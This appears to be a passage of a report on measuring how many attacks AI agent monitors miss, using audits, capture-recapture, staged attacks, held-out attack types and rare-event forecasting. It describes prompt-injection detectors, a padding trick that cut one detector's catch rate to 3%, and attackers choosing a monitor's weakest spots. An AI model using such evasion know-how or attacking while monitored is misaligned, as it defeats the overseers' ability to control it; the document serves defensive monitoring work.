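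Reading every flag avoids this difficulty. If reviewers can tell real attacks from false alarms, the operator can divide the number of confirmed attacks by the catch rate. The operator still needs the right catch rate but doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate.

If a monitor flags nothing, reweighting its flags cannot recover the true number of problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checks the work of transaction agents in production and recognizes only about a fifth of the problem patterns. The judge raised no flags in the paper's main batch. Where it did raise flags, correcting for missed problems multiplied the apparent rate by three to six. This is only a rough illustration, because the catch rate is measured over problem patterns and the flag rate over single conversation turns. An operator who used a per-session catch rate to correct a per-action flag rate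 would make the same mistake.

The correction also assumes that the catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same in deployment as in the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* makes this assumption for 65,704 pairs, based on 164 that people had labeled. The assumption may be reasonable for a judge of documents that weren't written to fool it. It fails for the catch rate when attackers choose when to act, and it can fail for the false-alarm rate when ordinary work changes.

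### What rare attacks do to alerts

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors meant to catch agents that have obeyed malicious instructions planted in a web page, email or other tool output. The detectors read the record of each finished session and send suspicious records to an analyst. In eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of them varied that share.

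Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and tested them on 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. They set each detector's threshold in advance so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector, a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent calls and features such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

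At its threshold, this detector caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, it would raise about 15 true alerts and 188 false ones per 1,000 sessions, a precision of 7.6%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the precision would be 0.4%. These alert counts and precisions are calculated from the measured rates, not observed in a real deployment. Analysts reviewing these alerts would have to be very careful, because wrongly confirming even a few percent of the false ones would add substantially to the count of attacks.

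The detector's precision depended as much on the mix of harmless sessions as on the attack rate. The test set contained 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 225 "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary ones and 38.7% of the hard ones. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard.

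Because of this, using a benchmark's false-alarm rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula can give a badly wrong estimate of the attack rate. Suppose an operator uses this detector's 77.1% detection rate and 19.2% false-alarm rate, and the true attack rate is 2%. The formula estimates an attack rate of −10.5% if all the operator's harmless sessions are ordinary, and 35% if all of them are hard. The estimate is negative even if the share of hard sessions only falls from 27% in the test to 20% in deployment.

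More capable monitors had the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo, another benchmark, but 31.3% of those in AgentDrift. The false-alarm rate differed eightfold between the two benchmarks, so an operator can't infer much about its own traffic from either figure.

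The attackers in these tests do not adapt to the detector, and only one of the eleven earlier evaluations included attackers who do. A side experiment suggests how much adaptation could matter. The simple detector relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, which the attacker can control. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the outputs that carried the planted instructions, the detector's catch rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, well below its 19.2% false-alarm rate. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still work on the agent. At that catch rate, the detector would flag an attacked session less often than a harmless one. The flag rate would therefore fall as attacks increased, and an operator watching it would think the situation was improving.

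### Random audits of what the monitor passed

The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of the actions the monitor did not flag and count the attacks it missed. These audits may also deter attackers.

Often they will find none. Let *q* be the share of passed actions that are attacks. If reviewers recognize every attack they see, the chance that *n* audits find nothing is

(1 − *q*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*nq*)

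which falls to 5% when *nq* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. With 95% confidence, then, *q* is at most 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If reviewers audit 3,000 passed actions and find no attacks, the operator can say that at most 0.1% of passed actions are attacks. Abbasi and colleagues used a bound of this kind for a detector that flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions. They put its false-alarm rate at no more than 0.4%, and the rule of three gives 0.36%.

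If at most 0.1% of passed actions are attacks, a million actions could still include nearly 1,000 missed attacks. Showing that fewer than one passed action in a million is an attack would require auditing three million passed actions and finding no attacks.

The limit also rises if reviewers overlook attacks. If they spot only a share *s* of the attacks they review, it becomes 3/(*sn*). For 3,000 clean audits, the limit doubles to 0.2% if reviewers spot half of the attacks and rises to 1% if they spot a tenth.

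Audits that find attacks are more informative, because they help distinguish between the rows of the table that the flag rate could not separate. If the catch rate is 85.5%, 3,000 audits by perfect reviewers should find 0.3 missed attacks on average. If the catch rate is 30%, they should find about four, and if it is 10%, about 18.

Suppose reviewers audit 3,000 of the 989,420 actions that the monitor passed and find four attacks. That rate implies about 1,320 missed attacks among all the passed actions. Adding the 600 that reviewers confirmed among the flags gives about 1,920 attempts per million actions, so the estimated base rate is 0.19% and the estimated catch rate is 31%. The 95% interval for the count of four is about 1.1 to 10.2, so the base rate could be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.40%, and the catch rate from 63% down to 15%. Even this small audit is enough to reject the published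 catch rate of 85.5%.

The calculation treats the audited actions as independent draws. If an agent spreads one attack over dozens of actions in a session, reviewers may need to see the whole session to recognize it, and several of the malicious actions they find may belong to the same attack. Sampling entire sessions and measuring both the catch rate and the base rate per session is safer.

### When auditors miss things too

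Random audits show what competent reviewers can find, which may be much less than what is there. The clearest evidence comes from *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025), which studied random audits of 105,167 American taxpayers for the years 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their income overall, but only 0.6% among the top 0.01% of earners.

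The IRS's random audits implied that the top 0.01% evaded less than 0.05% of the tax they owed, but its other audits suggest that this isn't because the very rich are more honest. Those audits, which target suspicious returns, reached about 17% of the group each year and led auditors to recommend $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded 1.2% of the tax it owed.

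Guyton and colleagues then looked for people who were probably evading tax when they underwent a random audit. After the US government began a crackdown on offshore accounts in 2008, tens of thousands of taxpayers disclosed accounts they had not reported. Of those who first disclosed an offshore account between 2009 and 2011, 187 had earlier gone through a random audit. The auditors had noticed the unreported account in fewer than five cases.

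Auditors did not specifically check for unreported foreign accounts before tax year 2009, so this result is weaker evidence against random audits than it seems. But 41 of those with US addresses and accounts in tax havens were audited after the checks began, and auditors again caught fewer than five of them, or at most 10%. The samples are small, and the list over-represents people whom audits missed, because anyone caught by a random audit would have had nothing left to disclose later.

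Audits also missed much of the underreported income at private businesses. Auditors who examined an owner's personal tax return usually did not check whether the business had reported its income correctly. A smaller program that randomly audited the businesses themselves found that they underreported about 20% of their net income, five times as much as the audits of individuals had detected.

Guyton and colleagues stress that these were limits of the audit procedures at the time, not of random sampling itself. They explain the pattern with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, such as the cost of setting up a shell company, to make detection less likely. This is worth paying for someone with a lot of income to hide. An attacker with a lot to gain from one action would likewise put more effort into concealing it, so an operator should expect reviewers to be least likely to spot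 the attacks that matter most.

### Detection-controlled estimation

If some reviewers are better than others, comparing their results helps estimate what the weaker ones miss. *An econometric analysis of income tax evasion and its detection* (Feinstein, 1991) used this idea to estimate how much tax evasion goes undetected even in a thorough audit. The method, detection-controlled estimation, fits two equations at once. One predicts how much a taxpayer evades from characteristics such as income and whether the person owns a business. The other predicts what fraction of the evasion the examiner finds, with a separate detection rate for each examiner who has enough cases. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applied a similar approach to more than 1,000 plant inspections.

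The tax study covered 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, with individual detection rates for 43 examiners in each year. Total evasion was 1.94 times the detected amount in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985, so examiners found about half of it on average. The resulting estimate of lost tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion. The IRS had estimated $84.9 billion, mainly by having examiners go over returns again with information that the original examiners lacked. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement is some reason to trust both.

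However, comparing examiners shows only their relative skill. Suppose two reviewers each receive a random half of an agent's transcripts, and one finds attacks in 2% of their half while the other finds attacks in 1%. The first appears to be twice as good at finding attacks. But the results fit two explanations equally well: 2% of transcripts contain attacks and the reviewers catch 100% and 50% of them, or 4% contain attacks and the reviewers catch 50% and 25%.

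Feinstein acknowledges this problem and gives an example in which the data determine only the product of the average evasion rate and the average detection rate, not either one separately. In the tax model, the absolute level depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Feinstein assumes, for instance, that the unexplained variation in both evasion and detection is normally distributed, and that examiners never report evasion that didn't happen. Feinstein says the estimate is, in effect, anchored by a set of "best" examiners, who have the highest detection rates and are the standard against which the model measures everyone else.

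Some of the model's results suggest caution. It estimated that examiners were slightly worse at finding overstated deductions than hidden income, even though deductions leave a paper trail. It also estimated that senior examiners detected less than junior examiners in 1982 (37% against 50%) but more in 1985 (52% against 34%). Senior examiners may really have improved that much in three years, but the model may also have had trouble separating evasion from detection.

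The IRS now uses the method in its official estimates, and it makes a large difference. Guyton and colleagues note that official figures put unreported income at 11% of the total for the period they studied, compared with the 4.0% that random audits detected. But the IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) explains that the method infers what the top examiners would have found if they had conducted every audit. It can therefore correct for differences in examiners' skill, but it is unlikely to account fully for evasion that even the top examiners rarely detect, such as unreported income from offshore accounts.

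### A sudden rise in scrutiny

An unexpected increase in scrutiny can show how much had gone unnoticed before. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied the increase that followed the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large American public companies were Andersen clients when the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. They all had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search hard for old problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were searching too.

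Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, comparing 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. The frauds started before anyone knew that scrutiny would increase, so the increase could not have deterred them.

If both groups committed fraud equally often, and if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, then

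normal detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

Auditors uncovered 21 securities frauds. The reported ratio implies that 7 were among the former Andersen clients and 14 among the others. That is 1.98% of the first group and 0.58% of the second, so the normal detection rate is 0.58/1.98, or about 29%.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
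| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities fraud uncovered by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud in class-action lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

The best single estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). It combines the first two rows, since auditors are well placed to find those problems. Dyck and colleagues conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, roughly three times the share that are caught.

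The assumption that both groups were equally fraudulent is surprising, given Andersen's reputation. Dyck and colleagues checked it with eight measures of actual or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also compared the groups on frauds detected from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. But the ratio for class-action lawsuits was still 0.63, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

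The new scrutiny probably did not expose every fraud, and any it missed would make the calculated detection rate too high. If it exposed only 80%, the true normal detection rate would be 80% of the calculated one, or about 26% instead of 33%. The method therefore gives an upper limit on detection and a lower limit on fraud. These limits would still hold if the scandal also brought more scrutiny to the other companies, since that would make the two groups look more alike and raise the calculated detection rate.

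### Asking people anonymously

Researchers can also ask people whether they cheated, if they can make it safe to answer honestly. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes a technique, invented by Warner, that randomly selects which statement a person responds to. Suppose each athlete rolls a die in private. If the roll is one to five, the athlete answers "true" or "not true" to "I have used doping substances". If it is six, the athlete responds to "I have never used doping substances" instead. A researcher who sees the answer "true" doesn't know which statement it refers to, so the answer doesn't reveal whether the athlete has doped.

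If *d* is the share who have doped, the share who answer "true" is

(5/6)*d* + (1/6)(1 − *d*).

If 43.3% answer "true", then *d* is 40%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with 5/6 as the catch rate and 1/6 as the false-alarm rate. But here the researcher knows both rates exactly, because the die sets them.

Ulrich and colleagues gave a randomized survey of this general type to 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Athletics Championships and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, the survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the championships and 57.1% at the games had doped in the past year. Biological tests were positive for only 0.5% and 3.6%, respectively.

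Dividing one figure by the other does not give the catch rate of a doping test, because the survey asked about a whole year, while a test can detect only what remains in the body when officials take the sample. An athlete who stopped in time would count as doping in the survey but correctly test negative. Even so, the difference is too large to treat the test results as an estimate of how common doping is.

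The survey figures are uncertain too. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) revisited them using further evidence, and *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of two survey methods. Respondents may not trust the procedure or may not follow it. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* warns that self-report studies probably undercount doping because they rely on people to admit it.

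### Which methods work for AI agents

Unlike a tax authority, a company that runs AI agents can keep a complete record of what its agents did and review that record as often as it likes. This makes the Arthur Andersen comparison easier and more reliable. The company can pick a random sample of old transcripts that have already been through the usual monitoring and have a team investigate them as thoroughly as possible. Because both levels of scrutiny apply to the same transcripts, the company doesn't need to assume that two groups are equally guilty.

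For example, suppose the usual process caught six attacks in a sample of 10,000 transcripts, and the thorough investigation finds those six and 14 more. Then the usual process caught at most 30% of the attacks in the sample. The investigators could use a newer model, compare the transcripts with system logs, and check whether the agent's work does what the agent claimed. A company could do a version that takes less work each time it upgrades its monitor, by running the new monitor on old transcripts and having people check what it flags. Old transcripts are better than new ones because the agents could not have known about the extra scrutiny, whereas an announced audit might change how often they attack.

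Random audits of passed actions are practical too, provided the operator measures how many attacks the reviewers miss. Feinstein suggests giving reference cases to outstanding examiners to calibrate the rest. A company can also plant staged attacks among the audited transcripts and count how many the reviewers spot. If they spot half, the four attacks found in the earlier example should count as eight. The estimated base rate then rises from 0.19% to 0.32%, and the monitor's estimated catch rate falls from 31% to 19%, assuming that reviewers still recognize every attack the monitor flagged. The base rate is even higher if real attackers hide their work better than the testers did, as they may.

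The variation between reviewers is also easy to use, because a company can assign transcripts at random and so doesn't have to correct for differences in the cases each reviewer received. It can do even better by giving two reviewers the same transcripts. Suppose one finds ten attacks, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The first reviewer found four of the second's eight, which suggests that the first finds about half of all attacks and that there are about 20 in total. Unlike the tax model, this method gives an absolute number, but only if the reviewers work independently and every attack is about equally hard to find. If some attacks are hard for everyone, both reviewers find mostly the easy ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimated total is too low. Two AI reviewers built on similar models would probably miss many of the same attacks, so a person and a model,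 or two very different models, would make a better pair.

Surveying the agents is the least promising method. Randomized response works only if respondents believe nobody can trace their answers, and an agent has little reason to believe this of a company that can read its transcripts. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks couldn't report on them anyway. The operator can ask an agent at the end of a task whether it broke any rules, but should treat the number of confessions as a minimum. An anonymous survey of the staff who use the agents might work better, since they may have seen misbehavior and fixed it without reporting it.

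All of these methods miss attacks that leave no trace in the record and attacks that every available reviewer would mistake for honest work. Their estimates also apply only to the agents that produced the transcripts. A new model may have different aims and different beliefs about where the monitor is weak, so a company that replaces its agents every few months needs to repeat the estimate about as often. Between estimates, it can look for changes in traffic patterns, much as economists infer informed trading from order flow.

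## Choose and weight the staged attacks

Before a new agent starts work, the company has to rely on staged attacks, because audits and old transcripts only show how the monitor has handled agents already at work.

A pool of staged attacks is a sample of what the testers thought of, had time to build and could get to work. If the monitor catches 855 of 1,000 staged attacks, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 88%. The interval accounts only for chance in which attacks these testers staged. Staging ten times as many would narrow it by about two thirds, but the estimate would get no closer to the catch rate on attacks these testers would never have staged. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), changing only the testers' methods moved one monitor's measured miss rate from under 1% to 23%.

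### Covert tests at airports

Undercover testers have tried to get fake bombs and guns past US airport screeners for more than two decades, often successfully. In 2007, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, carried homemade explosive and incendiary devices through checkpoints (Kutz and Cooney, 2007, *Aviation Security*). The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later ran tests at eight airports and found failures in equipment, procedures and people. *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015) calls the results "disappointing and troubling" and says they were consistent across every airport.

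The exact results are classified. The trade publication IFSEC Global gives a failure rate of 95% for the 2015 tests. For a new round in 2017, DHS OIG (2017) published only a summary, which mentions vulnerabilities in screener performance, equipment and procedures. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". IFSEC Global called the change a dramatic improvement, but outsiders can't check whether the testers hid the same items in the same ways both times. If the 2017 attacks were easier to spot, the failure rate could have fallen without any improvement in screening.

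The inspector general's latest report, from November 2025, again raised serious concerns. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department let only 13 people see a key finding, and the leaders of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, were not among them. The recommendations were still unresolved in March 2026.

These tests are good evidence that the checkpoints had serious gaps. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) gives several reasons why the tests are much weaker evidence about the share of real attacks that would get through.

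One is that screeners sometimes knew about the tests. When a contractor repeated tests that local TSA staff had been running at their own airports, screeners did worse. TSA blamed the difference partly on local staff failing to keep their tests secret. GAO later found that at one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognized a test because officials always hid the items in the same bag. TSA had by then begun sending teams from headquarters to repeat the local tests. GAO compared about 15,600 results and found that the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints in all three six-month periods. Each time, the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable data.

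Staged attacks on an AI monitor can share features that give them away, such as the same invented server names in every transcript. A monitor that picks up on these features will score better in the test than it would against real attacks. Testers can check for this by staging harmless work in the same environment. If the monitor flags that work more often than ordinary traffic, it is probably reacting to signs of staging.

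The local tests also underrepresented the PreCheck lanes, where passengers whom TSA considers low-risk get lighter screening. TSA's Security Operations office, which oversaw the tests, relied mainly on professional judgment to pick 30 scenarios for 2017. Only one involved PreCheck lanes, though TSA's own risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios that used them. An attacker who could get into a PreCheck lane would probably prefer it, so an average over the 30 scenarios gives that attacker far too little weight.

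TSA's Inspection office, which runs separate tests, pays more attention to intelligence about terrorists' plans. But its officials told GAO that they generally don't spend their limited resources testing vulnerabilities they already understand well. This makes sense for finding new gaps, but it is a poor way to estimate a catch rate because it leaves out weaknesses an informed attacker would be likely to use.

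Several of Inspection's practices are worth copying. It picks airports at random, tests different checkpoints simultaneously, and leaves after the first round because word spreads. It also decides in advance which results to exclude, so nobody can drop inconvenient ones later. Before a 2016 redesign, its findings applied only to the airports it had visited. Random selection removed that limit, but the same method won't work for attackers because there is no list of them to draw from.

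It isn't clear whether the testers were better or worse than real attackers. Roth's auditors had no "special knowledge or training", which suggests that a professional might get through more often. But the auditors also faced no prison sentence if caught, which may have made it easier for them to stay calm.

### Keep the attacks in groups

Testers have to choose which attacks to stage, but an evaluator can keep those choices from determining the final figure. The evaluator lists the kinds of opportunity the agent will have, stages attacks in each, and estimates a separate catch rate for each. The evaluator then weights these rates by how often each assumed attacker would act on each kind of opportunity.

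The list should separate opportunities by differences that an attacker could notice and use, such as the type of action, the length of the task or the system the agent is working on. If half of a group's opportunities have a 10% chance of detection and half have 50%, the group's catch rate is 30%, but an attacker who can tell the halves apart faces only 10%. Testers should also record how each attack worked and why the monitor missed it, so that they can regroup the results later. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) criticized TSA for not systematically recording the causes of failed tests. Officials replied that a failure often has several causes, which is a reason to record all of them.

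Suppose testers stage 100 attacks in each of the three groups from the earlier example, and the monitor catches exactly as many as expected.

| Group | Staged attacks | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well covered | 100 | 95 | 95% | 91% to 99% |
| Middle | 100 | 80 | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| Weak | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21% to 39% |

The interval for the weak group comes from the standard error of a proportion,

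√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9 percentage points, on either side of 30%. (This formula is rough for rates near 0% or 100%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate there, gives 89% to 98% for the well-covered group.)

The monitor caught 205 of the 300 attacks, so a tester who pooled them would report 68.3%. This is the catch rate for an attacker who makes a third of its attempts in each group. The testers made the groups equal for convenience, so the equal split isn't evidence of how an attacker would behave. A more useful figure is the attempt-weighted rate, which is the sum of *wc* over the groups, where *w* is the share of an attacker's attempts that fall in a group and *c* is the group's catch rate. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of *w*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of attacks staged in the group.

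| Assumed attacker | Attempts in the well-covered, middle and weak groups | Catch rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on every opportunity | 70%, 20%, 10% | 85.5% | 82% to 89% |
| Acts on the middle and weak groups | 0%, 67%, 33% | 63.3% | 57% to 69% |
| Recognizes 80% of weak opportunities, mistakes 10% of others for weak | 41%, 12%, 47% | 62.6% | 58% to 67% |
| Recognizes 80% of weak opportunities, mistakes 1% of others for weak | 8%, 2%, 90% | 36.2% | 28% to 44% |
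| Acts only on the weak group | 0%, 0%, 100% | 30% | 21% to 39% |

All five rows use the same 300 results. Which figure applies depends on assumptions about the attacker. Staging more attacks would not settle it, because the intervals for the top and bottom rows are already far apart.

The weights can themselves depend on the measured catch rates. Suppose the attacker's cutoff is 75%. The monitor caught 80% of attacks in the middle group, so this attacker should avoid it. But the interval for that group extends down to 72%. If the true rate is 74%, the attacker acts there too, and the overall catch rate is 59% instead of 30%, but the expected number of misses also rises, from 70 to 122. When a group's interval includes the cutoff, the evaluator should calculate the result with and without attacks in that group, and report the number of misses alongside the catch rate.

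Testers also have to decide how many attacks to stage in each group. If they staged 300 attacks in proportion to the opportunities in each group, only 30 would fall in the weak group, and the interval there would run from about 14% to 46%. Putting all 300 in the weak group would narrow it to between 25% and 35%. Testers rarely know in advance which group is weak, so they can start with a small number of attacks in each and then concentrate on the groups where the monitor does badly.

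These intervals treat every staged attack as independent, which is often too generous. Testers may have five ideas for attacking the weak group and write 20 variations on each. If a monitor that recognizes one variation tends to recognize the others, the 100 attacks contain much less information than 100 separate ideas would. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of variations per idea and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 20 variations and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8. The 100 attacks are worth about 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 10% and 50%.

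### Importance weighting

Attacks don't always fall into neat groups. They may differ in length, in how much harmless work surrounds the harmful step, and in many other ways at once. Importance weighting handles this by giving each staged attack its own weight,

weight = how common such attacks are among the attacker's attempts / how common they are among the staged attacks

The estimated catch rate is the total weight of the attacks the monitor caught, divided by the total weight of all staged attacks.

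In the three-group example, an attacker who acts everywhere makes 70% of its attempts in the well-covered group, which has a third of the staged attacks. Each of those gets a weight of 2.1. The weights in the other two groups are 0.6 and 0.3, so the estimate is

(95 × 2.1 + 80 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.3) / 300 = 256.5 / 300 = 85.5%

as before.

The method becomes unreliable when testers staged few of the attacks that the attacker prefers. Suppose only 5 of the 300 staged attacks are in the weak group, but the attacker makes half of its attempts there. Each of the five gets a weight of 30, while the others get about 0.5. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 20, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from 20 attacks, because five of the 300 results carry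 half the total weight.

Weighting can't help with a kind of attack that the testers never staged, because there is no result to weight. The evaluator can still work out how much the omission might matter. Suppose the monitor catches 85.5% of an attacker's attempts of the kinds that the testers staged, but a fifth of the attacker's attempts are of other kinds. The monitor might catch none of those or all of them, so the overall rate lies between 68.4% and 88.4%. An informed attacker who finds a kind of attack that wasn't staged might use nothing else, and then the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

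### Hold out each known type

Designers of face recognition systems have the same problem. Someone can fool one with a photograph, a mask or makeup, and people keep inventing new disguises. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, start from what the attacker would choose. They define the attacker's payoff as the one behind the cutoff rule, minus the cost of preparing the attack. They argue that attackers can estimate the chance of detection by trial and error and by learning from each other. If all types of attack cost the same to prepare, a rational attacker picks the type the detector is least likely to catch.

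They expect attackers to use cheap methods more often than expensive ones, but set all preparation costs to zero as a worst case. This overstates the danger if the attack detected least often requires, for example, an expensive silicone mask.

Designers can measure the lowest detection rate among the attack types they know. For unknown types, Khodabakhsh and Akhtar suggest training the detector without each known type in turn, then testing it on that type. They use the worst result as a "rough estimate" of how the detector would do against the best attack it wasn't trained on.

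They tested this on 966 videos of 13 types of attack and 660 videos of real faces. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks the detector misses equals the share of real faces it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. When their combined detector had trained on examples of all 13 types, its error rate on the worst type was 8.5%. When they held each type out of training in turn, the error rate on the worst type was 27.8%.

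Three of the five earlier detectors in the comparison did much worse. They were no better than guessing on makeup that hides the wearer's identity when they had not trained on it. One of them had an error rate of 4.0% on paper cut-outs that cover part of the face but 72.3% on the makeup, so an attacker who knew this would choose makeup.

The worst-type error of one version of Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's detector fell from 33.5% with no examples of the held-out type to 18.3% with five. A company that monitors agents therefore has reason to keep looking for new kinds of attack, even if it finds only a handful of examples of each.

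To apply the method to an AI monitor, the developers have to keep the held-out kind of attack out of everything they use to build it, including the training data, the instructions and the choice of threshold. A team that has already tuned its monitor on all its staged attacks would have to redo the tuning for each held-out kind. Testing the finished monitor on one kind at a time measures only how well it catches attacks its developers prepared for.

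Even a careful version is likely to be too optimistic about informed attackers. Researchers had already thought of the held-out types, and a truly new attack may be less like any of them. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar put attacks designed around a detector's weaknesses in a separate category and assume that these make the detector useless. Holding out ordinary types does not show how a monitor would handle such attacks.

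### Retest the worst group

The argument for looking at the least-detected type can lead an evaluator into the opposite mistake, which is to take the worst measured result at face value. Suppose there are 20 groups, the monitor catches 90% of attacks in every one, and the testers stage 20 attacks in each. Any one group has a 4.3% chance of showing 15 catches or fewer, a rate of 75% or less. The chance that at least one of the 20 groups does so is

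1 − (1 − 0.0432)^20 = 59%

and the chance that at least one shows 80% or less is 94%. A monitor with no weak group at all will therefore usually appear to have one.

If the team then works on the supposed weakness and tests that group again, the catch rate will probably return to around 90%. The team will think its fix worked, although there was nothing to fix.

The solution is for the evaluator to use the original results only to pick the worst group, then stage perhaps 100 new attacks in that group and calculate the catch rate from those alone. If the true rate is 90%, the new result will most likely fall between 84% and 96%, and if it is 75%, between 67% and 83%.

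Retesting several of the lowest-scoring groups is safer than retesting only the lowest, because chance can make another group score below the one with a real problem. A group with a true catch rate of 70% has a 24% chance of scoring 80% or more in 20 trials. With 19 other groups in the test, one of them could easily score lower.

The same care applies whenever people choose a result because it is extreme. If testers try 20 ways of writing attacks and report the one the monitor catches least often, they should rerun it on new tasks. Developers who compare several monitors on the same attacks and keep the best one have the reverse problem, because luck probably raised its catch rate.

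Chance probably also made both of Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's figures somewhat too high, because each is the worst of 13 results and each attack type has only 74 attack videos on average. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the 19-point difference between the figures, because both are the worst of the same 13 types.

### From a thousand attacks to a million

A test with 1,000 staged attacks can't contain many one-in-a-million cases, but a large deployment can. An attacker with enough opportunities to choose from might find one that the monitor misses far more often than anything in the test.

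*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such extremes. The paper studied how often language models give harmful answers, but the calculation for missed attacks would be similar. An AI monitor may give different verdicts on the same transcript, so a tester can run each staged attack through it many times and record the share of runs in which it misses the attack. Most attacks may have a miss probability near zero, but the forecast uses only the highest probabilities.

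Let *Q*(*n*) be the miss probability that only one attack in *n* exceeds. It is roughly what an attacker could expect from the best of *n* attacks. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) = *A* + *B* ln *n*

which is a straight line if the left-hand side is plotted against ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and then extend it. The form comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. The method assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

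In practice, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor. Suppose one staged attack in 100 has a miss probability above 1%, and one in 1,000 has a miss probability above 5%. Then −ln *Q* falls from 4.61 to 3.00, so the factor is 0.65. Applying it repeatedly gives the rest of this table.

| Attacks to choose from | −ln *Q* | Miss probability of the best one |
| --- | --- | --- |
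| 100 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1.27 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 44% |

A monitor that never missed more than about 5% of the time in the test could thus have a weak spot where it misses 44% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. It would be 33% if the 5% had been 4%, and 53% if it had been 6%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by using small samples to forecast results for larger ones that they had also measured. For harmful instructions about chemical and biological substances, they used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a system look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a curve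 to all the values instead of only the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, though many of these probabilities were tiny. The experiment closest to a monitor test estimated probabilities by repeated sampling, as a tester would have to. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but not to certify that a monitor is safe.

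Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, since running each of 1,000 attacks 100 times requires 100,000 verdicts. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers could stop sampling queries unlikely to rank among the highest.

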